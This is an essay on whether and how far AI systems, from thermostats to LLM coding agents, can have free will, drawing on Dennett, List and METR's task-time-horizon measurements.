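# Degrees of free will in AI systems

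## What free will means here and which AI systems are in question

Free will is the capacity to choose and control one's actions. Philosophers have debated it almost always with humans in mind. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) held that it is an evolved capacity for self-control and that it comes in degrees, which raises the question of whether some AI systems have more of it than others. His writings suggest four measures: how far ahead a system plans, how many options it weighs, how well it monitors itself and how well it resists distraction. Dennett never published these as a scale for machines, so applying them to AI extends his ideas.

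The systems in question range from a thermostat to a coding agent. The thermostat compares a room's temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off. The coding agent is an LLM agent, which is a large language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools, memory and instructions, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. Such agents can work for hours on a software project. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to do much of the work of rewriting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in the programming language Rust. He discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him. Willison (2026) reports on his blog that the job took 5.9 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of fresh input and 690 million tokens of output. At list prices, that comes to about $165,000.

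A thermostat and a coding agent both detect the state of their surroundings and act to bring about a target state. The coding agent may have a freedom that the thermostat lacks, or it may just have far more of something the thermostat has a trace of.

### Determinism and compatibilism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes free will as a significant kind of control over one's actions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also defines it as a capacity to control one's actions, but adds that the capacity is unique to persons. That restriction is better left out here because it would settle the question for AI without examining any AI system.

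As a starting point, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* loosely defines determinism as the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. The encyclopedia's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out two arguments that determinism threatens free will. The first is that if the past and the laws allow only one future, nobody could ever have acted otherwise. The second is that if conditions sufficient for an action existed long before the agent did, the agent is not the action's ultimate source. The worry is easy to see in computers, because the same program in the same state with the same input does the same thing. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, but this randomness gives them no extra control.

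Compatibilism is the view that an agent can have free will even if earlier events and the laws of nature fix every event. Some compatibilists, including Dennett in his earlier work, deny that free will requires the ability to do otherwise. Others keep that requirement but reinterpret the ability. On the classical interpretation, "she could have done otherwise" means that she would have done otherwise if she had wanted to.

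The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple case that refutes that analysis. Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond-haired dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily takes the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, so the analysis implies that she could have. But she could not want to, so she could not have picked it up in any sense that matters. The classical analysis also sets far too low a bar for machines, since even a thermostat would have done otherwise if its target had been set differently.

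Comparing computer programs by how free they are assumes compatibilism, which almost 60% of professional philosophers accept, according to a survey by Bourget and Chalmers. Sceptics such as Derk Pereboom and Robert Sapolsky reject compatibilism and see nothing to compare, because they think no person or machine has free will.

### List's three conditions

Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, has turned the compatibilist idea into a checklist for machines. According to List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, an AI system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

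- Intentional agency: the system acts towards goals, guided by states that work as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there is more than one course of action that the system could take.
- Causal control: the system's own beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

Each condition is necessary for free will, and the three together are sufficient. List (2019) had already taken this position about free will in general in *The naturalistic case for free will, part 2*. Rocks, tomatoes, armchairs and stoves do not have free will because they are not agents. Neither consciousness nor moral responsibility is one of the conditions. List thinks moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will.

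List argues that even a deterministic program can meet the condition on alternatives, because what is possible depends on the level of description. At the level of single binary operations, the computer's complete state fixes its next state. A description in terms of beliefs, goals and options is much coarser. Many different low-level states fit the same high-level description, and they may lead to different actions, so several actions remain possible given only that description. A critic will say that List mistakes missing detail for an open choice. List replies that if the best explanation of a system's behaviour treats it as an agent choosing between options, the possibilities at that level are the ones that matter for free will. The argument depends on this reply, which will not persuade someone who thinks only the physical level can settle what is possible.

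Causal control depends on two "what if" tests. When someone raises an arm to vote yes in a committee, the arm would have stayed down without the intention to vote yes, and it would still have gone up with that intention in slightly different circumstances. The exact state of every neuron explains the action less well because it is far more specific than the action requires. For an AI system, the question is whether its actions vary systematically with its representations and goals, or whether only low-level states of the algorithm explain them.

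List sees no reason to credit a thermostat with choice. One can say that it "believes" the room is too cold and "chooses" to turn on the heating, but a mechanical description explains its behaviour just as well and more simply. He treats a chess computer the same way, because a fixed function from board positions to moves captures everything it does. A system may count as making choices if it is so complex that nobody can in practice explain it without mentioning goals and options. List treats the success of such an explanation as evidence that the system really is an agent, much as successful physics is evidence that there really is gravity. In this way he tries to answer the objection that his account might seem to make free will depend on how clever the people doing the explaining are.

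List does not claim that any current system meets the three conditions. Martela, whose 2025 paper builds on the same conditions, claims that agents using large language models do. Intentional agency is probably the hardest condition for these agents to meet. A model may give conflicting answers to differently worded prompts, which is evidence against its having stable beliefs. But List cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models had learned internal representations of places and dates that held up when the prompts varied. This is decent evidence that the models have something like a map of the world, but agency also requires the map to guide action, which this finding alone does not establish.

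### How an LLM agent works

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the mechanism using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Around the language model sits an ordinary program, the harness, and the two take turns:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request, for instance to add a diagram to a project's documentation.
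2. The model takes in the prompt as tokens and generates more tokens.
3. If the new text is a request to use a tool, such as a command to display a file, the harness carries out the command.
4. The harness adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model.
5. The loop repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message to the user in place of a tool request.

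The model only turns text into text, so the harness has to open the file and change it. The model also keeps no memory from one pass to the next, so the harness has to send the history again every time. In the Bun project, Willison counts 72 billion tokens that the system reread from a cache, in addition to the fresh input. In total, the models took in more than a hundred tokens for each one they produced.

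Every model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one pass. When a conversation approaches that limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and continues. An agent that has worked for hours may therefore be acting on a condensed record of what it did earlier.

"The AI system" can thus refer to several things. The bare model is the trained network, which can produce a command but cannot execute it. The agent is the model together with its harness, tools and stored memory. A run is one episode of the agent's work on a task. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* shows that a run can continue after its harness crashes. Its engineers keep the log of events outside the harness, so a new harness can read the log and resume from the last event. Separate sessions are less continuous. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*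 quotes Anthropic as saying that each new session of a long project begins with no memory of the previous ones. Anthropic's solution was to have the agent leave files to be read in the next session.

It matters whether one is judging the model alone or the model together with the program that runs it, called the harness. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, and engineers changed the harness to compensate. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this habit, so the fix was no longer useful. Someone who had seen Sonnet 4.5 only in the changed harness would have credited the model with persistence that came partly from the harness. Tools similarly affect a model's options, since it can do far more with a command line than in a plain chat window.

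For List, free will belongs to the AI system as a whole, not to the hardware it runs on. He does not choose between model, agent and run, but the agent seems the natural candidate because it is what acts. He compares a system waiting for its next prompt to a hibernating animal whose agency is dormant. On that comparison, a run is a period when the agent is awake. However, tests observe only runs, and a claim that one model is freer than another is incomplete unless the harness and tools are specified.

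### Four claims about degrees

People who say that AI systems have "more" or "less" free will may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the underlying capacities vary. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimate that by October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These are a company's figures about its own product and may be somewhat flattering, but hardly anyone disputes that some agents can work unaided for longer than others.

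The capacities that free will requires could vary continuously without free will itself varying. Age increases continuously, for example, but a citizen gains the right to vote all at once at a set age. Free will could likewise depend on a standard that a system either meets or fails. On a graded account, a system has free will to a greater or lesser extent. List allows that judgments of free will may come in degrees, although his definition reads like a checklist.

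Even if free will comes in degrees, it does not follow that all systems can be ranked in a single order. A chess program may look many moves ahead but can only move pieces on a board, while a coding agent has thousands of commands available but loses track of its plan after an hour. There may be no answer to which is freer, just as there may be no answer to whether a sprinter or a marathon runner is the better athlete. The same difficulty may arise within a single capacity. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but completed only 25% of the work on software for serving models.

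The most ambitious claim is that numbers can express how much freer one agent is than another. A ranking alone cannot show this. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by which scratches which, and puts corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, although diamond is several times as hard. Saying that one agent is twice as free as another would require a unit of freedom as well as a ranking.

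## Dennett's account of freedom as self-control that evolved by degrees

Dennett developed his view over four decades, chiefly in *Elbow Room* (1984), *Freedom Evolves* (2003) and lectures late in his life. He thought free will was a matter of control, and that people who feared determinism had confused controlling an action with causing it.

### Causation and control

In *Elbow Room*, Dennett proposes that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants it to be in. A controller therefore needs a goal and some means of acting on the thing it controls. It also needs feedback about that thing's state.

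Dennett's Amherst Lecture in Philosophy, *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), uses ballistic trajectories and remote control to show that causing something is different from controlling it. Whoever fires a bullet causes its entire flight, but nobody controls it once it leaves the barrel. If the shooter sees the target step aside, they can do nothing about it. A guided missile obeys the same physical laws, but it measures the target's position in flight and corrects its course.

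If determinism is true, events in the distant past caused everything a person does today. But the past has no goals and gets no feedback, so it does not control anyone. Someone who could move a person's limbs at will with a transmitter would threaten that person's freedom, and would threaten it just as much in a world with some randomness. Dennett concludes that autonomy, by which he means self-control, does not depend on whether determinism is true.

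In the lecture, Dennett agrees with a remark by Sam Harris, a writer who denies free will: "A puppet is free as long as he loves his strings." He takes loving one's strings to mean protecting them from anyone who would use them to turn one into a puppet. That requires some privacy of thought, since a rival who can read an agent's plans can exploit them. Dennett thinks many people have inflated this reasonable wish for privacy into a wish to be absolutely unpredictable, which freedom does not require. The title of a lecture he gave in 2020, *Herding Cats and Free Will Inflation*, also refers to this inflation, and to the difficulty of herding animals that each steer themselves.

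Even a very capable LLM agent has very little of this privacy, because whoever runs its harness can usually read the history of its work and could alter it.

### Degrees of freedom

Engineers count a system's degrees of freedom, the independent ways it can vary. A robot arm that can only swing at the shoulder has one. If it also has a hinge at the elbow and a wrist that both bends and twists, it has four. The extra joints let the hand reach around obstacles, but something has to set the position of each one, or the arm flops about. In the Tufts Now interview *Our Brains, Our Selves* (2020), Dennett calls a degree of freedom "an opportunity for control". Extra degrees of freedom make an agent freer only if it can control them.

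Dennett says humans have millions of degrees of freedom because they can direct their thoughts as well as their limbs. They can think about distant places, the past and the future, and they can plot schemes or write novels. Opposing processes in the brain compete, and whichever wins takes control for a while. Dennett contrasts the brain, which has no boss, with older AI programs, in which a central controller handed out the tasks.

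*Evolution Beyond Determinism* (Brincker, 2015) quotes Dennett's line "you are the loop" from *Freedom Evolves*. Dennett means that a person is the whole process of deciding, spread out over time and across the brain. If he is right, we can credit an LLM agent with control without first finding the one part of it that makes the choices. This is another reason to judge the agent as a whole rather than the model alone.

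Self-control can also mean giving up options. Dennett's example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song, which lured sailors to their deaths. He stopped his rowers' ears with wax and had them tie him to the mast. While the song lasted, he had fewer options than any of his crew, but he was carrying out his own plan. If we measured self-control by counting the options open at that moment, he would rank lowest, even though his self-control was working best then.

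Dennett also tells a joke about a Maine farmer who drops a quarter down an outhouse hole and throws a five-dollar bill after it. The farmer won't climb down for a quarter, so he gives himself a better reason. Like Ulysses, he treats his own future behaviour as something he can manage.

### Evitability

In *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett argues that a deterministic world can contain plenty of "evitability", his word for avoidability. His model is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off and change in steps. Book Excerptise's *Freedom Evolves* summarises the rules. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise goes off. A cell that is off comes on if exactly three of its neighbours are on.

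Suppose three cells in a horizontal row are on and all the cells around them are off. Each end cell has one neighbour that is on, so it goes off. The middle cell has two, so it stays on. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three, so they come on. The row is now vertical, and the next step makes it horizontal again. Every state of the grid allows exactly one next state, so this world is deterministic.

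Larger patterns are easier to describe without mentioning cells. A "glider" moves diagonally across the grid, one square every four steps. An "eater" destroys a glider that runs into it and then regains its own shape. Enthusiasts have worked out how to build logic gates from such patterns, and how to build a general-purpose computer from those gates. A pattern could therefore, in principle, detect an approaching glider, compute its path and move aside while every cell obeyed the rules. For Dennett, that would be real avoidance. Scientific American quotes him as saying that deterministic rules can generate "complex adaptively appropriate structures" capable of action and control.

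In *Pulling Our Own Strings*, an interview with *Reason*, Dennett gives the example of a baseball that is going to hit someone's head until the person sees it and ducks. The same ball would have hit someone who was looking the other way. Determinism does not imply fatalism, the belief that the ball will hit no matter what anyone does, because what the person does is one of the causes of what happens.

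Better prediction allows more avoidance. Dennett asks the interviewer to imagine crossing a field in a thunderstorm. Someone who learns a pattern in the lightning can time the run, but nobody can do so if it strikes at random. Dennett even thinks people have more freedom if determinism is true, because they can then predict more reliably what will happen next. In his review of *Freedom Evolves*, the philosopher John Martin Fischer (2003) says a landmark in Dennett's evolutionary story comes when creatures begin to speculate about the future and make choices that head off threats.

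One can object that earlier events had already settled that the person would duck, so the ball was never going to hit anyone and there was nothing to avoid. Helen Steward, in *Determinism and inevitability*, also suggests that the most natural interpretation of Dennett's argument is open to a serious objection.

In a passage from *Elbow Room* that Brincker quotes, Dennett answers that nobody can change the course of history in any kind of world, because history is whatever actually happens, whether or not anything determined it. So avoiding a harm has to mean doing something without which the harm would have occurred, rather than removing it from the actual future. This keeps avoidance possible but makes it very common. A heater with a thermostat prevents burst pipes in this sense, and few people would call it free.

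### The ladder of creatures

Dennett distinguished better avoiders from worse ones with a ladder of four kinds of creature, described in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996). Darwinian creatures, on the lowest rung, have fixed behaviour. Blind variation produces many types and the environment kills off the badly designed ones, but no individual learns anything. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out different actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards. They can improve within a lifetime, but they have to make a mistake to learn from it, and the first mistake may kill them.

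Popperian creatures try out actions on an inner model of the world and discard those that turn out badly there. Dennett named them after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that foresight lets our hypotheses die in our stead. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, equip themselves with tools that others have designed, most importantly words. Someone who has learned arithmetic, or the idea of a deadline, can consider plans that would never have occurred to a solitary thinker.

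The Popperian step matters most for comparing machines. In the *Reason* interview, Dennett borrows a distinction from the AI theorist Gary Drescher. A situation-action machine follows a list of rules for what to do in each situation. A choice machine works out the outcomes of different actions, then chooses according to the value it places on each outcome. Both are machines, Dennett says, but "one of them is much more free than the other". He was explaining human freedom, but the comparison applies directly to computer programs.

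Language gives creatures a way to examine their own behaviour. In Cashin-Garbutt's *Tackling the hard questions of neuroscience* (2019), an interview for the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, Dennett says that several possible behaviours compete in an animal and it carries out the winner, with no further check on how well that behaviour is going. Humans need such a check because they give and take advice. A mother uses advice to guide her infant, and the growing child discovers that it can influence itself in the same way. To do so, it has to pay attention to what it is doing and why.

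Dennett illustrates the result with the phrase "it seemed like a good idea at the time". Anyone who can say this and mean it must remember how they judged the situation and now be judging that judgment. They can then change their policy as well as the single action. He told Tufts Now that frogs notice all kinds of things, but he doubts they can notice their own noticing.

LLM agents do not fit neatly on any rung of Dennett's ladder. As creatures evolved, each kind kept the abilities of those below it. A language model starts with words and reasoning patterns that humans developed, so it resembles a Gregorian creature, but it may fail to do what a rat can do, such as learn lastingly from a mistake. Experiments are needed to determine whether it previews the consequences of its actions, as a Popperian creature does. Its fluency in giving reasons is not enough evidence, because it learned from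 text full of people giving reasons.

### Deriving the four measures

Dennett came closest to listing the ingredients of free will in a sentence from his memoir, *I've Been Thinking* (2023), quoted in CAS-Group's *Free Will is the prize* (2025). He calls free will "an achievement" of normal human beings, who have learned to control their many degrees of freedom and to keep others from controlling them remotely. They do this by developing habits such as imagining and reflecting on the outcomes of possible actions.

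Together with his other texts, the sentence suggests four measures:

- **Planning horizon.** To imagine outcomes is to represent the future. Dennett's argument about evitability explains why looking further ahead matters, since an agent can avoid only those harms that it foresees in time.
- **Range of options.** The memoir speaks of possible actions and many degrees of freedom. *Elbow Room* adds a restriction, in a passage that Brincker quotes: an agent has a real opportunity only if it is informed about the situation and its deliberation will decide the outcome. A door that someone does not know about gives them no opportunity to leave.
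- **Self-monitoring.** Reflecting on outcomes includes asking how one's own earlier choices turned out. Dennett told *Reason* that a person who cannot notice what they are doing, or what it implies, is less responsible than one who can.
- **Resistance to distraction.** An agent that keeps others from steering it must hold on to its goals when they try to divert it. Ulysses at the mast shows that an agent may also have to guard against its own future impulses. But stubbornness is no virtue here, as Dennett's example of a digger wasp that mindlessly repeats a routine makes clear.

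This list is a reconstruction, not Dennett's own scale. The first two measures have the firmest basis in his writings. Bowen, in an encyclopedia entry on Dennett's view, similarly defines free will as the ability to select from a broad set of possible actions based on rational expectations about their consequences. The step from remote control to distraction is weaker, because a distraction may be an irrelevant noise that no rival caused.

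Another reader of Dennett could produce a different list, perhaps including privacy of thought or the ability to take advice. The most serious omission from the four measures is the choice of goals. An agent could do well on all four, planning for months, weighing thousands of options, catching all its own errors and ignoring every distraction, while serving an aim that somebody else had given it. Dennett's remarks about machines suggest that he would have called such an agent a tool.

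### Dennett on machines

In an interview with Cashin-Garbutt published on 2 January 2019, years before LLM agents came into use, Dennett defines free will as "the moral competence of an autonomous agent" and adds that "there are many degrees of autonomy". His first example is the self-driving car. He says the cars then in development would not be completely autonomous and would remain "very much a slave". A fully autonomous car could decide that it did not want to drive people around and do something else. Better sensors and longer route planning would improve the car's driving without bringing it any closer to full autonomy.

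His second example is a military drone that a human operates remotely. Dennett asks which of the operator's powers of control and decision engineers would have to move on board, and in what order, to make the drone autonomous. He meant this as a way to explain the mind without a little person inside who watches and decides. It also illustrates degrees of autonomy, because the operator has less to do with each power that moves on board.

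Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish pursued the idea in a talk that May. According to *Growing Autonomy (2)* (2019), a report on the event, they began by giving the drone sensors and a hierarchy of detectors for features of its surroundings. They then added controllers, each with an output that depends on the combination and strength of several inputs. The next problem was how the drone selects an action when the controllers conflict.

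Dennett told Cashin-Garbutt that deep-learning systems were "completely parasitic" because they did not set their own goals or explorations. Watson, IBM's question-answering system, depended entirely on the human understanding in the text it had processed, and he thought it could not solve novel problems. He told Tufts Now that he did not expect conscious AI within fifty years. He also did not want it. If engineers succeeded in making artificial colleagues, he said, they would be as autonomous as humans, who are very dangerous.

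Dennett died before LLM agents worked unaided for hours, and his remark about novel problems now looks wrong. An agent that rewrites a large program in another language meets faults that nobody has described before and has to find fixes by trial and error. His remark about goals has held up better. Claude did much of the work of rewriting Bun, but Sumner gave it the project. LLM agents do break a task into smaller goals of their own, which puts them somewhere between Watson and the car that would rather not drive.

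### The moral agents club

In the same interview, Dennett compares having free will to "being a member of the moral agents club". Members can take advice, plan ahead and imagine consequences. Small children and animals do not belong, because nobody can move them with reasons. In *Short take on a book* (Why Evolution Is True, 2021), the biologist Jerry Coyne finds the same idea in *Just Deserts*, Dennett's published debate with the philosopher Gregg Caruso. In the debate, the members are citizens whose upbringing has made them responsive to reason and to guidance from other responsible people.

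This fits poorly with the rest of Dennett's view. Dennett (2018), in *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018*, credits even bacteria, oak trees and ants with a simple kind of autonomy, yet only responsible adults belong to the club. He also generally disliked sharp boundaries. In *Freedom Evolves* he discusses the puzzle of the first mammal. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother, which seems to imply that mammals either go back forever or never existed. He advises us, in a passage Brincker quotes, to "quell our desire to draw lines". Yet in the same book, as quoted in *Reason*, he says that human freedom is "found in only one species, us". The philosopher John Gray, in a review that Book Excerptise reproduces, complains that this conviction comes from Christianity and has no basis in science.

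The two sides of the view are compatible if autonomy is a natural capacity and membership is a social status. In a lecture abstract in CMU Humanists' *Carl Sagan Fest, featuring Daniel Dennett* (2018), Dennett compares moral responsibility to money and ownership, which are real even though cultures created and maintain them. Membership can then be all or nothing, like the right to vote, while the abilities behind it vary. The boundary may still be blurred. Dennett accepted that we cannot tell whether some people are fully responsible, and he described growing up as gradually taking over responsibility for oneself.

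Dennett uses "free will" for the moral competence of club members, but bacteria, drones and coding agents differ mostly in autonomy. One program may therefore have far more self-control than another while neither has free will in his sense. The four measures would rank systems by the abilities from which free will develops.

Language models also complicate his reason for excluding animals. A user can often change what an LLM agent does by giving it a good argument, whereas nobody can talk a cat out of scratching the furniture. Dennett had other reasons for excluding machines. In his 2019 chapter "What Can We Do?", he compares robots to Superman, who is too invulnerable to make a credible promise. A person who breaks a promise may lose their liberty or reputation, but a program that its owners can copy and restore has much less to lose. He also told Tufts Now that artificial agents would need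 the same opportunities as people to learn from their culture how to behave and what to value. These conditions concern an agent's position in society, so better planning or self-monitoring would not meet them.

### Competence and freedom

Many critics accept Dennett's evolutionary story but deny that it is about freedom. Coyne, in Why Evolution Is True's *Sam Harris vs. Dan Dennett on free will* (2014), calls Dennett's solution largely semantic because it gives the name "free will" to an evolved ability of the human brain. Miessler, in *The Problem with Daniel Dennett's Free Will*, grants that humans have more competence and evitability than other animals, but cannot see how this makes anyone deserve praise or blame if earlier events and the laws of nature fix every outcome.

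Fischer, who agrees with Dennett that moral responsibility is compatible with determinism, states the objection more carefully. When people think of several paths as open to them, he argues, they picture paths that branch off from the actual past under the actual laws of nature. If determinism is true, there is only one such path. The person who ducks the baseball could have stood still only if something earlier had been different. Fischer does not think responsibility requires the freedom to take another path, but he regards that freedom as a real and natural thing to want, and he faults Dennett for dismissing it.

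Dennett answers a version of the worry about ultimate sources. Vallicella's *Dennett on the Consequence Argument Against Compatibilism* takes this version from *Freedom Evolves*. According to this version, neither the laws of nature nor the distant past is up to me, so if they fix whether I go or stay, that is not up to me either, and I am not free.

Dennett replies by returning to the example of mammals, which can have remote ancestors that were not mammals because the differences accumulated gradually. In the same way, he says, a choice can be up to me because it grew out of recent choices that were up to me, and those out of earlier ones. The series only has to go back far enough for there to be a self to whom the choice belongs. The analogy shows that a property can arise by small steps from things that lack it, but not that being up to someone is such a property, which is what the critics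 dispute.

In his second reply to Fischer, in *Natural Freedom*, Dennett concedes that one can define varieties of free will that determinism rules out, and says he chose to sidestep the argument for incompatibility rather than refute it. He claims that those varieties do not matter, and that the freedom people have reason to want is the ability to foresee trouble, consider what to do about it and act without being controlled by someone else. Fischer thinks Dennett has to show that the kind of freedom determinism rules out is not worth wanting, while Dennett thinks his opponents have to show that it is. More facts about evolution or computers would not settle this disagreement, although both could agree that one program controls itself better than another.

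A commenter on CAS-Group's post raises a version of the objection specific to machines. He spent his career writing software that observes an industrial process, evaluates possible actions and picks the best. He says that if the software could introspect, it might conclude that it had free will, but it does exactly what he designed it to do. He thinks humans are in the same position with respect to evolution. Dennett's distinction between causing and controlling answers this for humans. Evolution shaped people's brains but has no way to detect and correct what a particular person does, just as a shooter cannot control a bullet after firing it. Parents can correct their children for a time, but Dennett told *Reason* that they must eventually let go. The developer of an AI system may never let go. A company that reads its agents' output, retrains the model and changes the harness has goals,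 feedback and the means to act on both, so it is a controller in Dennett's sense.

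## Planning horizon: how far ahead a system's choices look

A system's planning horizon, the first of the four measures, is how far into the future it represents consequences and uses them to guide its present choice. If a language model writes a forecast of the next ten years but would act the same way today without it, those ten years are not part of its planning horizon.

The definition suggests testing a system's planning horizon by changing a distant consequence, keeping everything nearer the same, and seeing whether the present choice changes. For example, a coding agent's instructions might mention that the company will switch databases in six months. If the agent keeps all its database commands in one file, but would otherwise have scattered them, an event six months away has guided its choice.

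People easily confuse the planning horizon with the depth to which a program searches a game tree, the discount factor in reinforcement learning, and the length of task a system can finish.

### Search depth and discounting

A chess program considers its possible moves, the replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on. Its search depth is the number of moves it looks ahead. This comes close to a planning horizon, because the program represents future positions and picks its move by comparing them. But depth counts moves and not time. Twenty moves of fast chess may take two minutes, while a single step in a travel plan, such as flying to Tokyo, takes most of a day. A planner that thinks in larger steps sees further at the same depth. (How many branches it examines at each step is a question about its range of options.)

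A fixed search depth also causes a mistake called the horizon effect. A program that is bound to lose its queen may give up pawns just to delay the loss until after the last move it examines.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The designer usually sets a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by the discount factor raised to the power t. With a factor of 0.9, a reward 10 steps away counts for about 35% of its full value, and one 50 steps away for about 0.5%. If the program received a reward of 1 at every step forever, the weighted total would be 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the same as ten rewards at full value, so engineers say the program has an effective horizon of about 10 steps. With a factor of 0.99, the horizon is about 100 steps.

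Changing the discount factor can reverse a program's choice. If a program can take a reward of 1 now or 5 in twenty steps, a factor of 0.9 makes the later reward worth only 0.61, so the program should take the 1. With a factor of 0.99, the later reward is worth 4.09, so the program should wait.

The discount factor sets how much later rewards count in training, but a program can have a discount factor of 0.99 without representing the future at all. Some simple learners store a table with a score for every action in every situation, and they act by looking up the highest score. Rewards that arrived much later shaped those scores during training, but the program does not work out any consequences when it acts. In the terms that Dennett borrowed from Drescher, it is a situation-action machine.

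### METR's task time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, publishes the best-known figures on how long a task AI agents can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's task time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human takes to do the task.

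The current version uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. If no reliable time is available, METR uses an estimate. It then runs the agent several times on each task, marks each run as a pass or a fail, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to

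p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The chance is 80% when (t/h)^β equals 1/4, which puts the 80% horizon at h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's fit gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of only about 1 hour 10 minutes.

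The 50% horizon has grown quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts it at 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, at 16 hours or more, but warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The chart ended there, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

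All these numbers are rough. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and METR has human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks it rates at eight hours or more. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes the original suite for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025.

Better results can also shorten a model's fitted horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very short tasks. When METR replaced the model's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted logistic curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

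The time a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* notes that the model succeeded on a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but on about half of those that take four to sixteen. Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, human time barely predicts difficulty for AI. They conclude that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

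### Long tasks and short-sighted steps

A task time horizon of 12 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how far ahead an agent looks. Agents typically work for less time than that, finishing the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

An agent could have a long task time horizon with no foresight. Suppose a task is a series of steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of getting through n steps is 0.99 to the power n, which is about 50% for 69 steps and 80% for 22. If engineers halve the failure rate to 0.5% per step, the agent can get through 138 steps half the time, which doubles its task time horizon without making it look any further ahead.

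Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that real agents fail in roughly this way. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task, so its success rate has a half-life, the increase in task length that halves it. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon should then be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the same ratio of about 3 to 1 as in the example with steps. On METR's original suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR measured 15 minutes. Ord thought this was close enough, given the noise, and saw it as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

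The model fits newer agents less well. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fitted curves to METR's data on the 228-task suite. The slopes imply that the 50% horizon is about 4 times the 80% horizon for Gemini 3 Pro, nearly 6 times for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, and about 10 times for Opus 4.6.

By then Ord had changed his mind because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts that the risk of failure probably falls as an agent gets further into a task. Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, a more flexible curve in which a parameter k determines whether the risk rises or falls. Ord's original model is the special case k = 1. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI agents cluster around 0.6, which implies a ratio of between 6 and 7. For humans, k is about 0.37, so their success rate drops off more slowly on very long tasks.

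That conclusion may be premature, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make agents seem less likely to fail as they go on. Similarly, if half the light bulbs in a box are defective, the failure rate for the whole box falls as the bad ones burn out, but no bulb becomes more reliable. In a preprint for which AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafting, Zhao proves that a single success curve cannot distinguish this effect from a real fall in risk. He uses repeated runs of the same tasks to separate the two. He finds no evidence that the risk falls within a task, though his method relies on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data.

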